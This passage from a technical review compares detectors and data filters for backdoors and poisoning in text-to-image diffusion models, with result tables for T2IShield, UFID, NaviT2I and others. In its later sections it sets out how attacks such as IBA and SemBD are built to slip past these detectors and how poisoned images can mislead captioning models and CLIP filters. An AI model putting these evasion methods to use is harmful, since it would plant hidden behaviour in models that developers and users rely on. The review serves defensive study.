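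UFID reports that its scores for triggered and harmless prompts were almost indistinguishable on BadT2I, using a trigger that turns a motorbike into a bicycle. The paper then adds a second measure, the CLIP similarity between the prompt and the image, with its sign reversed so that a mismatch raises the score. A picture of a bicycle matches a prompt about a motorbike poorly, even if the pictures are varied. With both measures, UFID reached an AUC of 94% for swapped objects, 90% for added patches and 86% for changed styles, in a test with 100 prompts for each type.

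The adaptive attack against UFID was tested on a model that generates tiny images without a prompt, rather than on a text-to-image model. The attacker mixed ordinary pictures into the target so that the trigger would produce more varied results. UFID became less accurate as the share of ordinary pictures rose, but the attack soon stopped producing the target image. This result reflects the choice of target, a single fixed picture of Mickey Mouse. An attacker who wants the model to produce any cat in place of any dog can get varied results without giving up the target.

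### NaviT2I: one word with too much influence

Zhai et al. set out to detect backdoors that change only part of a picture. They first masked one token at a time by replacing it with an empty one, and measured how much the activity of the model's neurons changed at each denoising step. They tried this on 500 samples for each of four attacks. Masking a trigger token caused a larger change than masking an ordinary token, and the gap was widest in the early steps. The gap was smaller for BadT2I and EvilEdit than for Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion.

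The concentration in the early steps is useful because a detector then does not have to wait for the finished image. Zhai et al. give a mathematical reason for it. For a well-trained model, they show that the difference between the noise predicted with prompt c and with another prompt c′ has an upper bound of the order of

(1/α) × exp(−1/(2σₜ²))

where σₜ is the noise level at step t and α reflects how uncertain the prompt remains to someone who sees the image. The exponential is about 0.61 when σₜ is 1 but only about 0.0003 when σₜ is 0.25, so the prompt soon loses its influence as the noise disappears. Zhai et al. also switched between a triggered and a harmless prompt partway through a generation. The final picture matched the earlier prompt, even when that prompt had been in use for fewer steps. The theorem and the switching experiment explain why a detector should look early. That a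 trigger stands out from other words is a separate, purely empirical finding.

The detector, NaviT2I, turns this finding into a score in four steps:

1. It ignores very common words such as "a" and "on", which are unlikely triggers, and makes one copy of the prompt for each remaining token, with that token masked.
2. It runs the first denoising step for the original prompt and for every copy, always from the same initial noise.
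3. For each copy, it adds up the average changes in activity over the layers of the network and divides the total by the distance between the text embeddings of the original and the copy. The result, Vₖ, is the change in activity relative to the change in meaning caused by masking token k.
4. It divides the largest of these values by the mean of the ordinary ones, leaving out the top quarter:

score = max(V) / mean(V below its 75th percentile)

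The third step uses division because any important word affects the network. Removing "dog" from a prompt about a dog should affect the network a lot, but it also changes the prompt's meaning a lot. A stray invisible character adds hardly any meaning, so a large effect from it is suspicious.

Like Guan and colleagues, Zhai et al. set the threshold from harmless prompts alone, using the rule μ + mσ with m = 1.2. If the scores follow a normal distribution, this flags about 11.5% of harmless prompts, a high false-positive rate for an operator who wants to block whatever the detector flags.

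Zhai et al. tested eight variants of five attacks on Stable Diffusion v1.4, using 1,000 MSCOCO captions per variant, half of them with triggers. For the two attacks that target a single object, they kept a triggered prompt only if it activated the backdoor. They also ran T2IShield and UFID on the same prompts. The table gives the AUC in percent.

| Attack | Part of the image changed | T2IShield, norm | T2IShield, covariance | UFID | NaviT2I |
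|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling, hidden description | Whole image | 95.4 | 94.1 | 72.9 | 99.9 |
| Rickrolling, added attribute | Style | 50.3 | 80.2 | 69.1 | 99.8 |
| VillanDiffusion, one-token trigger | Whole image | 84.8 | 92.6 | 95.7 | 98.9 |
| VillanDiffusion, two-token trigger | Whole image | 85.0 | 98.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| BadT2I, one-token trigger | Patch | 51.2 | 62.1 | 47.6 | 97.0 |
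| BadT2I, sentence trigger | Patch | 48.7 | 70.7 | 62.4 | 89.7 |
| Personalization | One object | 63.0 | 68.5 | 64.0 | 99.8 |
| EvilEdit | One object | 51.2 | 57.8 | 42.7 | 85.5 |
| Average | | 66.2 | 78.0 | 69.3 | 96.3 |

NaviT2I matched or beat the older detectors on every attack, but its accuracy at the chosen threshold averaged only 89.3%. For Rickrolling with a hidden description, the AUC was 99.9% but the accuracy was only 91.2%, so a different threshold would have separated the prompts almost perfectly. If all the errors were false positives, the false positive rate was 17.6%. For VillanDiffusion with two tokens, the accuracy was 98.9%, so the false positive rate was at most 2.2%. As with T2IShield, the false positive rate seems to vary from one backdoored model to another.

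EvilEdit was the hardest case, with an accuracy of 71.7%, or a detection rate of about 55% assuming a false positive rate of 11.5%. Accuracy on the BadT2I sentence trigger was 79.2%, which implies a detection rate of about 70% under the same assumption.

NaviT2I also works on newer models that use a transformer as the denoiser. On Stable Diffusion v3.5, it reached an AUC of 99.9% against Rickrolling with a hidden description and 82.8% with an added attribute. UFID scored 48.3% and 54.5%, close to guessing, because small changes to the prompt altered this model's images even when the trigger was present. T2IShield could not run because it requires the attention maps of a U-Net.

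Zhai et al. went further than the other two groups in testing adaptive attacks. An attacker might spread the trigger over several words so that no single word stands out. The sentence trigger in the table, "I like this photo.", does this to some extent and lowered the AUC from 97.0% to 89.7%. Zhai et al. note that this backdoor also went off by accident for 7% of harmless prompts, which makes it easier to discover.

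They also tried using a biblical writing style, rather than fixed words, as the trigger. The backdoor produced the attacker's image for only 28.5% of triggered prompts and activated by accident on 16.3% of harmless ones, so they did not count it as a working attack. In a third test, the attacker trained the model to keep its internal activity steady when a word is masked, and NaviT2I reportedly remained effective.

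Zhai et al. did not test a trigger based on sentence structure because they thought suitable sentences were rare in image captions. They also suspected that the U-Net is poor at picking up such features. That suspicion was probably wrong, since the clean-label attack from CVPR 2026 relies partly on sentence form and reportedly works.

### What each check costs

Zhai et al. timed the three detectors on the same graphics card, an RTX 3090, with 100 prompts.

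| Detector | Denoising steps per prompt | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| T2IShield, norm | 50 | 7.4 |
| T2IShield, covariance | 50 | 7.5 |
| UFID | 200 | 33.0 |
| NaviT2I | about 7 | 1.2 |

The comparison overstates NaviT2I's speed advantage. Almost all of T2IShield's 7.4 seconds is spent generating the picture, which a user with a harmless prompt wants anyway. Wang and colleagues measured the checks alone at 9.4 and 11.7 milliseconds on a faster card. NaviT2I adds 1.2 seconds to every harmless request, about a sixth of the time it takes to generate a picture. It saves time only when it blocks a prompt, because the picture is then never generated. For a service whose users almost never enter a trigger, T2IShield adds less time overall.

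NaviT2I also becomes slower as prompts get longer, because it needs one denoising step for the original prompt and one for each masked token. The MSCOCO captions had about six masked tokens on average. A prompt with 30 would need 31 steps, more than half the number in a normal generation, and Zhai et al. estimate that the worst case takes roughly as much computation as generating a whole image.

UFID requires the most computation because it generates several images per prompt, but an operator with enough memory can generate them at the same time, which shortens the user's wait without reducing the computation. In *Fine-grained Prompt Screening*, a 2025 paper that introduces another detector, Xu, Zhong and colleagues found that UFID took 18.7 seconds under these ideal conditions, about 43% longer than T2IShield's 13.1 seconds.

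### The assumption behind the detectors

T2IShield and UFID use different signals but fail on the same attacks. In tests by Zhai et al., both did well when the trigger replaced the whole image but performed close to chance on EvilEdit, which swaps one object. Zhai et al. attribute this to a shared assumption they call trigger dominance, meaning that the trigger overrides the rest of the prompt, so the image stays much the same whatever the other words are. T2IShield detects a backdoor only if the trigger imposes its pattern on the other words' attention maps, and it can locate the trigger only if half the prompt still produces the attacker's image. UFID works only if the image stays much the same when "Iron Man" is added to the prompt.

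Xu and colleagues independently reached the same conclusion. They trained six backdoored models for each of four attacks and tested each model with 300 harmless and 300 triggered prompts. The figures are percentages.

| Attack | T2IShield, detection rate | T2IShield, precision | UFID, detection rate | UFID, precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 95.0 | 81.5 | 83.4 | 67.7 |
| VillanDiffusion | 85.3 | 64.8 | 100.0 | 96.8 |
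| Personalization | 14.7 | 34.3 | 7.1 | 26.7 |
| EvilEdit | 33.0 | 47.2 | 3.2 | 49.0 |

For personalization and EvilEdit, the precision of both detectors was below 50%. Since half the prompts were harmless, flagging prompts at random would have done about as well or better. T2IShield's search for the trigger failed too, with an F1 score of 9.4% for personalization and 0% for EvilEdit.

EvilEdit's trigger "beautiful cat" makes the model draw a zebra, but it controls too little of the picture to make the words' attention maps look alike or to stop an added phrase from changing the scene. If the prompt places the cat among walking people, the zebra appears among walking people too.

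All three detectors expect the trigger to dominate in some way. T2IShield and UFID expect it to dominate the whole picture, while NaviT2I's score requires only that one token affect the network far more than the typical token does. Zhai et al. reject trigger dominance as a basis for NaviT2I, and they are right that the method doesn't need a consistent picture or similar attention maps. But it still relies on this weaker form of the assumption.

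An invented example shows how this can fail. Suppose a prompt has six content words, and masking them gives the values 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 4.2, the last for the trigger. The mean without the top quarter is 1.0, and the score is 4.2. If three words form the trigger instead, the values might be 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 3.8, 4.0 and 4.2. The formula leaves out only the two highest, so the mean rises to 1.7 and the score falls to about 2.5, although the trigger words affect the network as strongly as before. Zhai et al. argue that longer triggers remain detectable because all their words usually have to be present, so masking any of them has a large effect. Each trigger word's Vₖ is then large, but the score compares the words with one another, and a short prompt with a long trigger has few ordinary words to compare against.

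GrainPS, a detector by Xu and colleagues, weakens the assumption further, since it needs only that the trigger distort a single object. It pairs each word in a prompt with each object word and checks whether the pair still means roughly what the object means. For example, "beautiful cat" and "cat" produce similar keys and values in the cross-attention layers of a clean model, but not in those of a model backdoored with EvilEdit. GrainPS uses the language model BERT as a reference for words that legitimately change the meaning, as in "motorcycle store". Xu and colleagues report F1 scores of 88.4% for personalization, 86.9% for EvilEdit, 96.7% for Rickrolling and 93.1% for VillanDiffusion. Other defenses don't look for specific signs of a trigger. Li, Liu and colleagues model how harmless generations develop and flag departures from that, while *PEPPER* (2025) proposes rewriting every prompt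 without first deciding whether it is suspicious.

Of the older detectors, T2IShield might well detect the clean-label attack, because the attack replaces the entire picture and trigger dominance tends to hold for backdoors of that kind. UFID could have more trouble because its random phrases might break the sentence form that the trigger requires. The backdoor would then switch off, and the varied images would look harmless. NaviT2I masks single words and leaves most of the sentence form intact, but the trigger also depends on a particular word choice, and masking that word might reveal the backdoor.

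## Whether filtering the training data removes the poison

Many developers already filter their training data for quality, and some of these filters might catch poison before a model trains on it. Researchers have tested them mainly on poison that has no hidden trigger and instead corrupts an everyday word such as "dog". The results are still relevant to backdoors, because in both cases the filter has to find a small number of tampered image-caption pairs in a large collection.

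### Filters that score each pair

In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) tested five defenses against their own poison. Nightshade makes faint changes to pictures, for example of dogs. People still see dogs, but a model trained on the pictures learns features of cats, and with enough of them it draws a cat when a prompt mentions a dog. The tool is meant to protect artists, so they had a reason to hope the filters would fail. But they made the test fairly generous to the filters by assuming the developer knows how Nightshade works and has the model that helped produce the poison.

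A CLIP-similarity filter removes the pairs whose image and caption match worst. A training-loss filter takes a clean model, adds noise to the image, and measures how badly the model predicts that noise with the caption as its guide:

loss = ‖noise added − noise predicted‖²

A wrong caption gives the model little help in reconstructing the image, so mismatched pairs tend to have a high loss. A gradient filter computes how each pair would change the model's weights and flags pairs whose effect is unlike that of the rest.

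| Filter | Poison | Detection rate (%) | False positive rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | Dirty-label | 89 | 10 |
| CLIP similarity | Nightshade | 47 | 10 |
| Training loss | Nightshade | 47 | 10 |
| Gradient outliers | Nightshade | under 32 | 10 |

The tests used 300 poisoned samples per concept. The loss filter missed 159 of them, and the attack's success rate fell by less than 5%. The CLIP filter lowered the success rate by less than 4%. Running both filters might help, but probably not enough. If each filter missed 53% of the samples independently, together they would catch about 72% (1 − 0.53²) and leave about 84 samples. Shan and colleagues report that 50 can be enough to make one large model draw cows when prompted for cars. The combined false positive rate would be 19%.

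Even if the filter discarded only 10% of the clean pairs, a developer with 500,000 of them would lose 50,000 to catch 141 poisoned ones. Shan and colleagues add that the clean pairs with the highest loss often contain unusual pictures, which help a model learn rare cases.

The CLIP filter does badly because the image and caption in a Nightshade pair match. Shan and colleagues suggest that CLIP responds mostly to an image's general content, whereas the image encoder in a text-to-image model has to preserve fine detail, so an alteration can affect the encoder but barely affect CLIP. They think a specially built matching model might detect more poisoned pairs, but they did not test one.

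A frequency check counts how often each concept appears and looks for a sudden rise, but natural variation can hide one. When Shan and colleagues drew two random samples of 500,000 image-caption pairs from LAION-5B, a web collection of billions of pairs, the frequency of more than 19% of concepts differed by over 30% between the samples. Adding 300 poisoned samples shifted the frequency of most poisoned concepts by less than 30%. The check should work better on a backdoor whose trigger is an odd character or an invented word, since 50 appearances would stand out if clean captions never contain it. It is unlikely to catch a trigger made of common words.

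### Replacing the captions

A developer can also discard all the captions and have a captioning model write new ones. If an attacker pairs a cat picture with a dog caption, the model will describe a cat, and the pair becomes harmless. Many developers already do this to improve quality. *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* (Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 13 popular text-to-image models. Three had no documentation on their training data or captions. Of the other ten, all eight released since OpenAI's DALL-E 3 in 2023 used captions from a vision-language model. Plain dirty-label poison would therefore be less effective in most modern training pipelines, at least the documented ones.

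Recaptioning lowered Nightshade's success rate by less than 6%. The captioning model still correctly wrote "dog", but the harmful alteration remained in the image.

Wu and colleagues attacked the captioning model itself by slightly altering pictures so that it would describe something else, such as a cat instead of a statue. Three open captioning models mislabeled 71% to 73% of the altered images from one collection and 89% to 93% from another. The researchers then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 with 125 mislabeled pairs for each of 25 concepts. The resulting models failed to draw the requested concept 88% to 98% of the time, compared with about 9% for a clean model. This "poison success rate" counts any image in which an automatic classifier does not recognize the concept, so it is looser than the ASR. The mislabeled pairs also made up a quarter of the training data (3,125 of 12,500 pairs),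 much more than most attackers could supply.

Wu and colleagues tested four filters on this poison, each set to remove 5% of clean pairs.

| Filter | Poisoned pairs removed (%) |
|---|---|
| Image quality | 6 |
| Caption quality | 1 |
| Training loss | 45 |
| CLIP similarity | 100 |

The two quality filters did about as well as removing pairs at random, or worse. The loss filter would leave about 69 of the 125 poisoned pairs for a concept, and the attack still succeeded 82% of the time with only 50. CLIP similarity separated poisoned pairs from clean ones perfectly because the poisoned pairs had wrong captions.

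That result did not hold against an adaptive attack. When Wu and colleagues altered the images so that CLIP, too, rated the wrong caption as a good match, the filter removed only 6% of the poison. They assumed that the attacker knew the filter and its settings, but keeping the choice of filter secret may not help much. The filter removed only 13% of the images from another version of the attack, which was built against eight public image encoders without the filter in mind. CLIP-type models may be too similar for switching between them to offer much protection.

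Wu and colleagues also tried to disrupt the alterations by showing the captioning model a compressed, blurred or noisy copy of each image. The developer still trains on the original, so the training images lose no quality. The figures below are percentages.

| Change to the copy | Mislabeled, basic attack | Mislabeled, adaptive attack | Poison success, basic attack | Poison success, adaptive attack |
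|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0 | 89 | 4 | 94 |
| Blur | 11 | 42 | 9 | 76 |
| Random noise | 26 | 63 | 58 | 86 |

JPEG compression, which takes almost no computation, stopped the basic attack completely. The adaptive attack was designed to survive compression and did. It also did much better than the basic attack against blur and noise, which it was not designed to survive. None of these changes would help against Nightshade or the clean-label attack from CVPR 2026, because the model would still train on the altered originals.

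DiffPure, a slower method that uses a diffusion model to clean images, did stop the adaptive attack, reducing mislabeling to 1.7%. It took about 45 seconds per image on one graphics card, or over 26 days for 50,000 images. It also blurred away real content, which made the captions worse and lowered the average CLIP similarity from 0.31 to 0.24. Developers commonly discard pairs below 0.2, which would remove more than a quarter of the dataset. Wu and colleagues used an existing model at its default settings, so a purifier made for this kind of image might do less damage.

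A developer can also have several models caption each image. When the developer used three models and chose among their captions almost at random, 38% of the altered images got a wrong caption, and the poison success rate was 60%. When the developer always chose the caption with the highest CLIP similarity, the figures rose to 99% and 84%, because the attacker had altered the images to make CLIP prefer the wrong caption.

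### Commercial captioning services

The abstract by Wu and colleagues reports an attack success of "over 73%" against commercial services from Google and Microsoft. These services describe pictures and are not content filters, so the result does not show whether an attacker can get prohibited images past moderation.

Google's service mislabeled 45% of the altered pictures, and Microsoft's mislabeled 42%. The 73% figure is the poison success rate after Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on Google's captions, using only mislabeled pictures. The same test with Microsoft's captions gave 82%. An attacker can also select mislabeled pictures, because anyone can pay to use the services. The researchers needed about five requests per image, while existing monitoring methods look for attackers who make thousands. In its reply to the researchers, Microsoft said their work had no security impact.

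### Detecting the alteration itself

A perturbation detector looks for the faint pattern that an attacker's tool adds to an image, whereas the filters discussed so far look for odd image-caption pairs. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) reports that its detector catches 99.98% of Nightshade images and flags no clean ones. The CLIP and loss filters caught 47%. The paper presents LightShed as an attack because it strips protection from artists' work, but a developer who fears poisoning could use the same program as a data filter.

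Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, describe how it works. LightShed trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds something from the compressed version. This one learns to ignore what the picture shows and rebuild only the added pattern. The detector then calculates the Shannon entropy of the rebuilt pattern:

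H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the pattern that has value i. A completely blank pattern has an entropy of 0, while one with four equally common values has an entropy of 2. LightShed flags the image if H is above a threshold, which makes sense if the autoencoder finds almost nothing to rebuild in a clean image. It can then subtract the pattern and keep the cleaned picture, so a false alarm need not cost the developer an image.

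Martin and colleagues examined why such patterns are detectable. The changes made by Nightshade and Glaze, a related tool that protects an artist's style, are regular and closely follow the content of the picture. Applying one tool after the other made the result easier to detect.

LightShed's weakness is that it needs training examples. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) explains that it learns from pairs of clean and altered versions of the same image, which anyone can produce when the tool that alters the images is public. Nightshade and Glaze are public and have over 8.8 million combined downloads, according to LightShed's project page, but someone planting a backdoor would have no reason to publish their tool.

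Foerster and colleagues say that a single LightShed model can recognize several kinds of alteration, so it might also recognize one it hasn't seen. But they report results for art-protection tools, not for the clean-label attack from CVPR 2026. If that attack leaves a similarly regular pattern, LightShed or a retrained version might find it. An attacker who knew about LightShed would try to make the pattern less regular, and Martin and colleagues are already exploring less regular patterns to help artists.

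A developer can also clean every image without deciding which ones are suspicious. Noisy Upscaling adds random noise to a picture, then restores it with an upscaling model. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models* uses a general image model, FLUX, as the denoiser and, like Noisy Upscaling, needs no examples of the attacker's alterations. These methods are promising against the clean-label attack because light noise alone reduced its success rate almost to zero, and the main objection was the grain it left behind. Martin and colleagues note that Noisy Upscaling removes alterations more easily from flat, smoothly colored art than from highly textured art, where the pattern blends in better.

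### Poison that no single image reveals

Each poisoned image in Silent Branding looks normal by itself, because a backpack can have a logo on it and a caption that mentions only the backpack is still accurate. But the same unfamiliar logo appears in many of them.

Jang found that adding the logos changed the CLIP similarity between image and caption by only 0.008 in both datasets tested. People who reviewed 25 poisoned and 25 original images rejected few of the poisoned ones, even though they knew some images might have been manipulated. GPT-4o, shown one image at a time, rejected slightly more poisoned images than the people did, but not many more than the number of originals it wrongly rejected.

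GPT-4o did find the logos when Jang showed it several images together and asked about the whole set. Once it noticed a logo in one image, it kept finding that logo in later ones. Jang gives examples of this but no detection rate. Jang also considers the method too expensive for routine use. A duplicate check would be cheaper but would probably fail, because only a small part of each image repeats.

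How well a check of whole sets can work depends on how common the logo is. Suppose that a reviewer looks at 20 randomly chosen images and always notices a logo that appears at least twice. If a share p of the dataset contains it, the chance of discovery is

1 − (1 − p)²⁰ − 20p(1 − p)¹⁹

If a developer looks at 20 randomly chosen training images, the chance that at least two contain the logo is about 98% when a quarter of the training images contain it, 26% when 5% do, and under 2% when 1% do. In Jang's main experiment, the attacker had to poison a large share of the training images. The logo appeared in only 10.5% of the model's pictures when a quarter of the training images were poisoned, and in 45% when all of them were. A developer who looked at a few dozen of those training images together would have a good chance of noticing the logo.

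Jang also tested versions with a trigger, which are backdoors in the usual sense. When the logo appeared only in pictures of backpacks, poisoning 5% of the data put it in 48.5% of the images generated for backpack prompts. A random sample of 20 training images would usually miss the poisoned ones. The developer could instead group images by caption words and review the backpack pictures together, where the logo would be much more common.

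*The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor* (2024) describes SilentBadDiffusion, an attack that spreads its poison even more thinly. It divides a copyrighted picture into parts and places them in different training images, with captions that name the parts. The captions are accurate, so a CLIP filter has no mismatch to find, and no image contains the whole copyrighted work. A particular prompt then makes the model put the parts back together. Poisoning 0.20% of the data was enough, and more capable models were easier to attack. Comparing whole training images with a list of protected works could miss the poison, but searching for matching fragments might catch it.

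### What a 6% miss rate leaves

Poison is hard to filter partly because someone has tried to hide it. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the German research center CISPA, shows how well filters work on images that nobody has tried to hide. The study tested more than 20 ways to find ordinary images of children, which some child-safety organizations want developers to remove from training data that also contains adult sexual content. The results below come from about 10,000 labeled image-caption pairs.

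| Best method using | Detection rate (%) | False positive rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Caption only | 58.8 | 5.9 |
| Image only | 87.9 | 10.9 |
| Image and caption | 93.9 | 35.0 |

The best method combined a vision-language model with a long list of keywords and flagged an image-text pair if either indicated a child. This raised the detection rate by 6 percentage points over checking the image alone, but more than tripled the false positive rate.

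In a dataset of 2 billion images, if 7% show children, as in the smaller dataset that Creţu and colleagues examined, a filter with these error rates would leave

2,000,000,000 × 0.07 × 0.061 ≈ 8.5 million images of children

and would wrongly remove

2,000,000,000 × 0.93 × 0.35 ≈ 651 million other images.

Creţu and colleagues ran the same filter on 34.3 million images from LAION-Face, a collection of pictures with faces. It detected 87.3% of the target images and missed an estimated 519,000. The models they trained on filtered data could still generate images of children, but it took more attempts. Koltermann (2026), in *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, puts the extra effort at up to about 10 prompts.

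A 6% miss rate is much less serious for poison, because there is usually far less of it. If an attacker places 50 poisoned pairs and the filter detects 94% of them, only 3 remain, whatever the size of the dataset. The clean-label attack still succeeded 87.5% of the time with 30 pairs, but 3 would probably be too few. The attacker would need more than 800 pairs to get 50 through the filter. A filter that found well-made poison as reliably as this one found children would be a strong defense, as long as the developer could tolerate the false positives. But the general-purpose filters tested on Nightshade catch less than half of its poison.

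Human review is slow for large datasets and can miss clean-label poison. At 10 seconds per pair, checking the 3,650 pairs in the clean-label experiment would take about 10 hours, which is realistic for a small company, but checking a million pairs would take about 2,800 hours. The annotators in the clean-label study accepted every poisoned pair.

### Which filter can detect which poison

The table compares what each filter can detect if it works as designed. The duplicate check and the review of whole sets are the least tested.

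| Method | Poison it can detect or neutralize | Poison it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Content filter | Pictures that show prohibited content | Anything that looks harmless |
| CLIP similarity | Captions that do not fit their images | Accurate captions, and images altered to mislead CLIP |
| Training loss | Pairs that a clean model finds hard to learn | Pairs that resemble ordinary data |
| Frequency check | Rare trigger words or characters | Triggers made of common words |
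| Duplicate check | The same picture used many times | Different pictures that share a detail |
| Recaptioning | Wrong captions, and triggers that exist only in the attacker's text | Altered images, and images that mislead the captioning model |
| Perturbation detector | Images altered with a known tool | Unaltered images, and perhaps unfamiliar alterations |
| Review of whole sets | Details that recur across images | Rare details and invisible changes |

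The clean-label attack from CVPR 2026 avoids most of these methods, but recaptioning might stop it. Recaptioning replaces the attacker's captions with ones written by a captioning model, so the altered images would rarely be paired with the trigger's sentence form during training. The same should hold for any backdoor whose trigger comes from the attacker's wording, unless the developer keeps some of the original captions. It would not hold for the backpack version of Silent Branding, because the captioning model would write "backpack" anyway.

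## Whether prompt-time detectors catch attacks built to avoid them

T2IShield looks for attention maps that resemble each other, UFID for images that barely change when the prompt does, and NaviT2I for one word with too much influence. These methods are public, so an attacker can design a backdoor that avoids those signs. Zhang and colleagues did this with the Invisible Backdoor Attack (IBA), which other papers also cite as *Trigger without Trace*. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a later attack, SemBD.

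IBA and SemBD largely defeated the older detectors they were tested on. Several new detectors followed in 2026. One of them, SET, had mixed results against IBA in its developers' tests. The main tests of two others, Backdoor Sentinel and NDDL, include neither attack.

### IBA: a sentence form with ordinary attention maps

IBA uses a rare sentence structure as its trigger. It alters the text encoder so that the attention maps of a triggered prompt differ from each other about as much as those of a harmless prompt, which removes the sign T2IShield uses to detect backdoors. IBA also defeats UFID, because adding, removing or reordering words breaks the structure and switches the backdoor off.

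Zhang and colleagues trained four backdoored copies of Stable Diffusion v1.4 for each attack and ran 100 triggered prompts on each copy. The detector columns give the percentage of prompts flagged.

| Model | Attack success rate (%) | T2IShield, norm | T2IShield, covariance | UFID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | | 9.64 | 6.34 | 15.42 |
| Rickrolling | 97.25 | 88.75 | 78.75 | 64.25 |
| VillanDiffusion | 99.50 | 96.75 | 93.75 | 86.25 |
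| BadT2I | 65.50 | 10.00 | 6.00 | 40.50 |
| EvilEdit | 75.75 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| IBA | 97.50 | 3.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Out of 400 triggered prompts, the norm test flagged 12, the covariance test 2 and UFID 3, so IBA's bypass rates were 97%, 99.5% and 99.25%. The tests flagged a larger share of prompts on the model without a backdoor, where every flag is a false alarm. If harmless prompts cause false alarms at the same rate on the IBA model, a prompt that UFID flags is less likely to contain the trigger than one it passes.

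EvilEdit, an older attack that swaps only one object, was almost as hard to detect as IBA. IBA's advance is that it escapes detection while replacing the whole picture, even though T2IShield and UFID are usually best at catching attacks that do this.

Using sentence structure as the trigger is not enough to defeat T2IShield. When Zhang and colleagues left out the part of their attack that makes the attention maps look ordinary, T2IShield's norm test detected nearly all triggered prompts. T2IShield may therefore also detect the clean-label attack from CVPR 2026, which also relies on sentence structure but can't directly shape the attention maps.

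### IBA in other researchers' hands

Li, Li and colleagues tested IBA against more detectors, again on Stable Diffusion v1.4. NaviT2I had an AUC of 54.9%, close to guessing. Two versions of Dynamic Attention Analysis, which tracks how attention to the end-of-prompt marker changes during denoising, reached 72.1% and 78.3%. T2IShield's norm and covariance tests had AUCs of 40.9% and 5.5%, and UFID had an AUC of 13.7%.

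An AUC of 5.5% means that a triggered prompt almost always looked less suspicious than a harmless one. If the defender reversed the score and flagged the least suspicious prompts, the AUC would be 94.5%. A defender facing an unknown attack would not know to do this, but could flag both unusually high and unusually low scores, though this would cause more false alarms. An attacker who expected this would aim for scores nearer the middle.

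Another, simpler explanation for the low AUC may be sentence structure, which is the same in every IBA prompt but varies among ordinary captions. A detector could react to that structure even without a backdoor. Running the same prompts on an unaltered model would show whether it does. Li, Li and colleagues explain how they built the test prompts for the other four attacks but not for IBA, so their results can't rule this out. The shared structure could also explain why any other detector appears to do well on IBA.

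Chen and colleagues also retested IBA, using Stable Diffusion v1.5, and found that NaviT2I flagged 82.95% of triggered prompts. That looks like a success for the detector until one sees its accuracy, which was 49.5% on a test with equal numbers of harmless and triggered prompts. In such a test,

detection rate − false positive rate = 2 × accuracy − 1

An accuracy of 49.5% makes the right-hand side −1%, so NaviT2I would have flagged about 84% of harmless prompts too. This estimate assumes that the detection rate and the accuracy come from the same prompts, which cannot be true throughout the paper. For Rickrolling, Chen and colleagues report a detection rate of 68.6% for NaviT2I, which would limit its accuracy to 84.3%, but they report an accuracy of 88.3%.

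Their copy of IBA was also worse than the original. Its attack success rate was 66.2%, and it damaged ordinary images. The Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far generated images depart from real ones, rose from 24.49 to 48.70, compared with a rise from 19.08 to 20.82 in the original experiment. A damaged text encoder could make harmless prompts look suspicious, which might explain the false alarms.

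Chen and colleagues found one limit to IBA's evasion. With their standard target, the covariance test flagged 0.2% of triggered prompts, much as Zhang and colleagues had reported. When they made the target a single object, the same test flagged 93.5%, with an accuracy of 83.0%.

### SemBD: a meaning instead of words

SemBD breaks the assumption that a trigger is a particular piece of text, because any wording of the same event activates it. In one example, any sentence about a cat chasing a butterfly in a yard produces a picture of an astronaut riding a horse on Mars. The attacker alters the cross-attention layers of the denoiser and chooses target pictures that contain several things, so that attention does not settle on one. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5 write 100 new wordings for their test and report an attack success rate of 100%.

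The table gives percentages for Stable Diffusion v1.5. The accuracy figures come from tests in which half the prompts were harmless.

| Measurement | NaviT2I | UFID | T2IShield, norm | T2IShield, covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged on a model without a backdoor | 9.76 | 18.65 | 11.41 | 5.39 |
| SemBD prompts flagged, target with several things | 12.00 | 20.05 | 25.80 | 2.00 |
| SemBD prompts flagged, single-object target | 34.0 | 15.7 | 100 | 98.0 |
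| Accuracy, target with several things | 52.5 | 39.5 | 57.0 | 48.5 |
| Accuracy, single-object target | 60.2 | 35.5 | 80.4 | 88.0 |

Against the standard version of SemBD, only the norm test flagged clearly more triggered prompts than it did on a clean model. But its detection rate was unstable, ranging from 12.0% to 36.4% when Chen and colleagues repeated the attack with six random seeds.

T2IShield failed mostly because of the choice of target image. When the target was a single object, both of T2IShield's tests detected almost every triggered prompt, even though the trigger was still a meaning rather than a specific word. To avoid detection, an attacker therefore has to choose a target with more than one object, which is a minor restriction.

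NaviT2I detected both versions poorly, probably because the subject, action, object and place all contribute to SemBD's trigger. Masking any of them may have a large effect, so no single word stands out.

Ordinary users could discover SemBD more easily than its detection rates suggest. Another of the tested triggers is a man on the street holding an umbrella. People could easily request this scene without meaning to activate anything, and they would get an image of a pizza and a drink instead. Incomplete versions of a trigger can also activate the backdoor. Prompts that left out the place did so 17.8% of the time on Stable Diffusion v1.5 and 30.0% of the time on the larger SDXL. Prompts that left out the subject did so 37.8% of the time on SDXL. An attacker could choose a rarer event, but then fewer people would trigger the backdoor.

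IBA and SemBD also require different countermeasures. Rewording every prompt should usually disable IBA, since its trigger depends on an exact structure. Zhang and colleagues consider an existing defense of this kind impractical because it degrades ordinary images. A careful paraphrase might degrade them less, but it would probably leave SemBD active because it preserves the prompt's meaning.

### Backdoor Sentinel: jumps in the predicted noise

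Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Sentinel*, look at how the denoiser's noise prediction changes from one step to the next. For a prompt c, they compute

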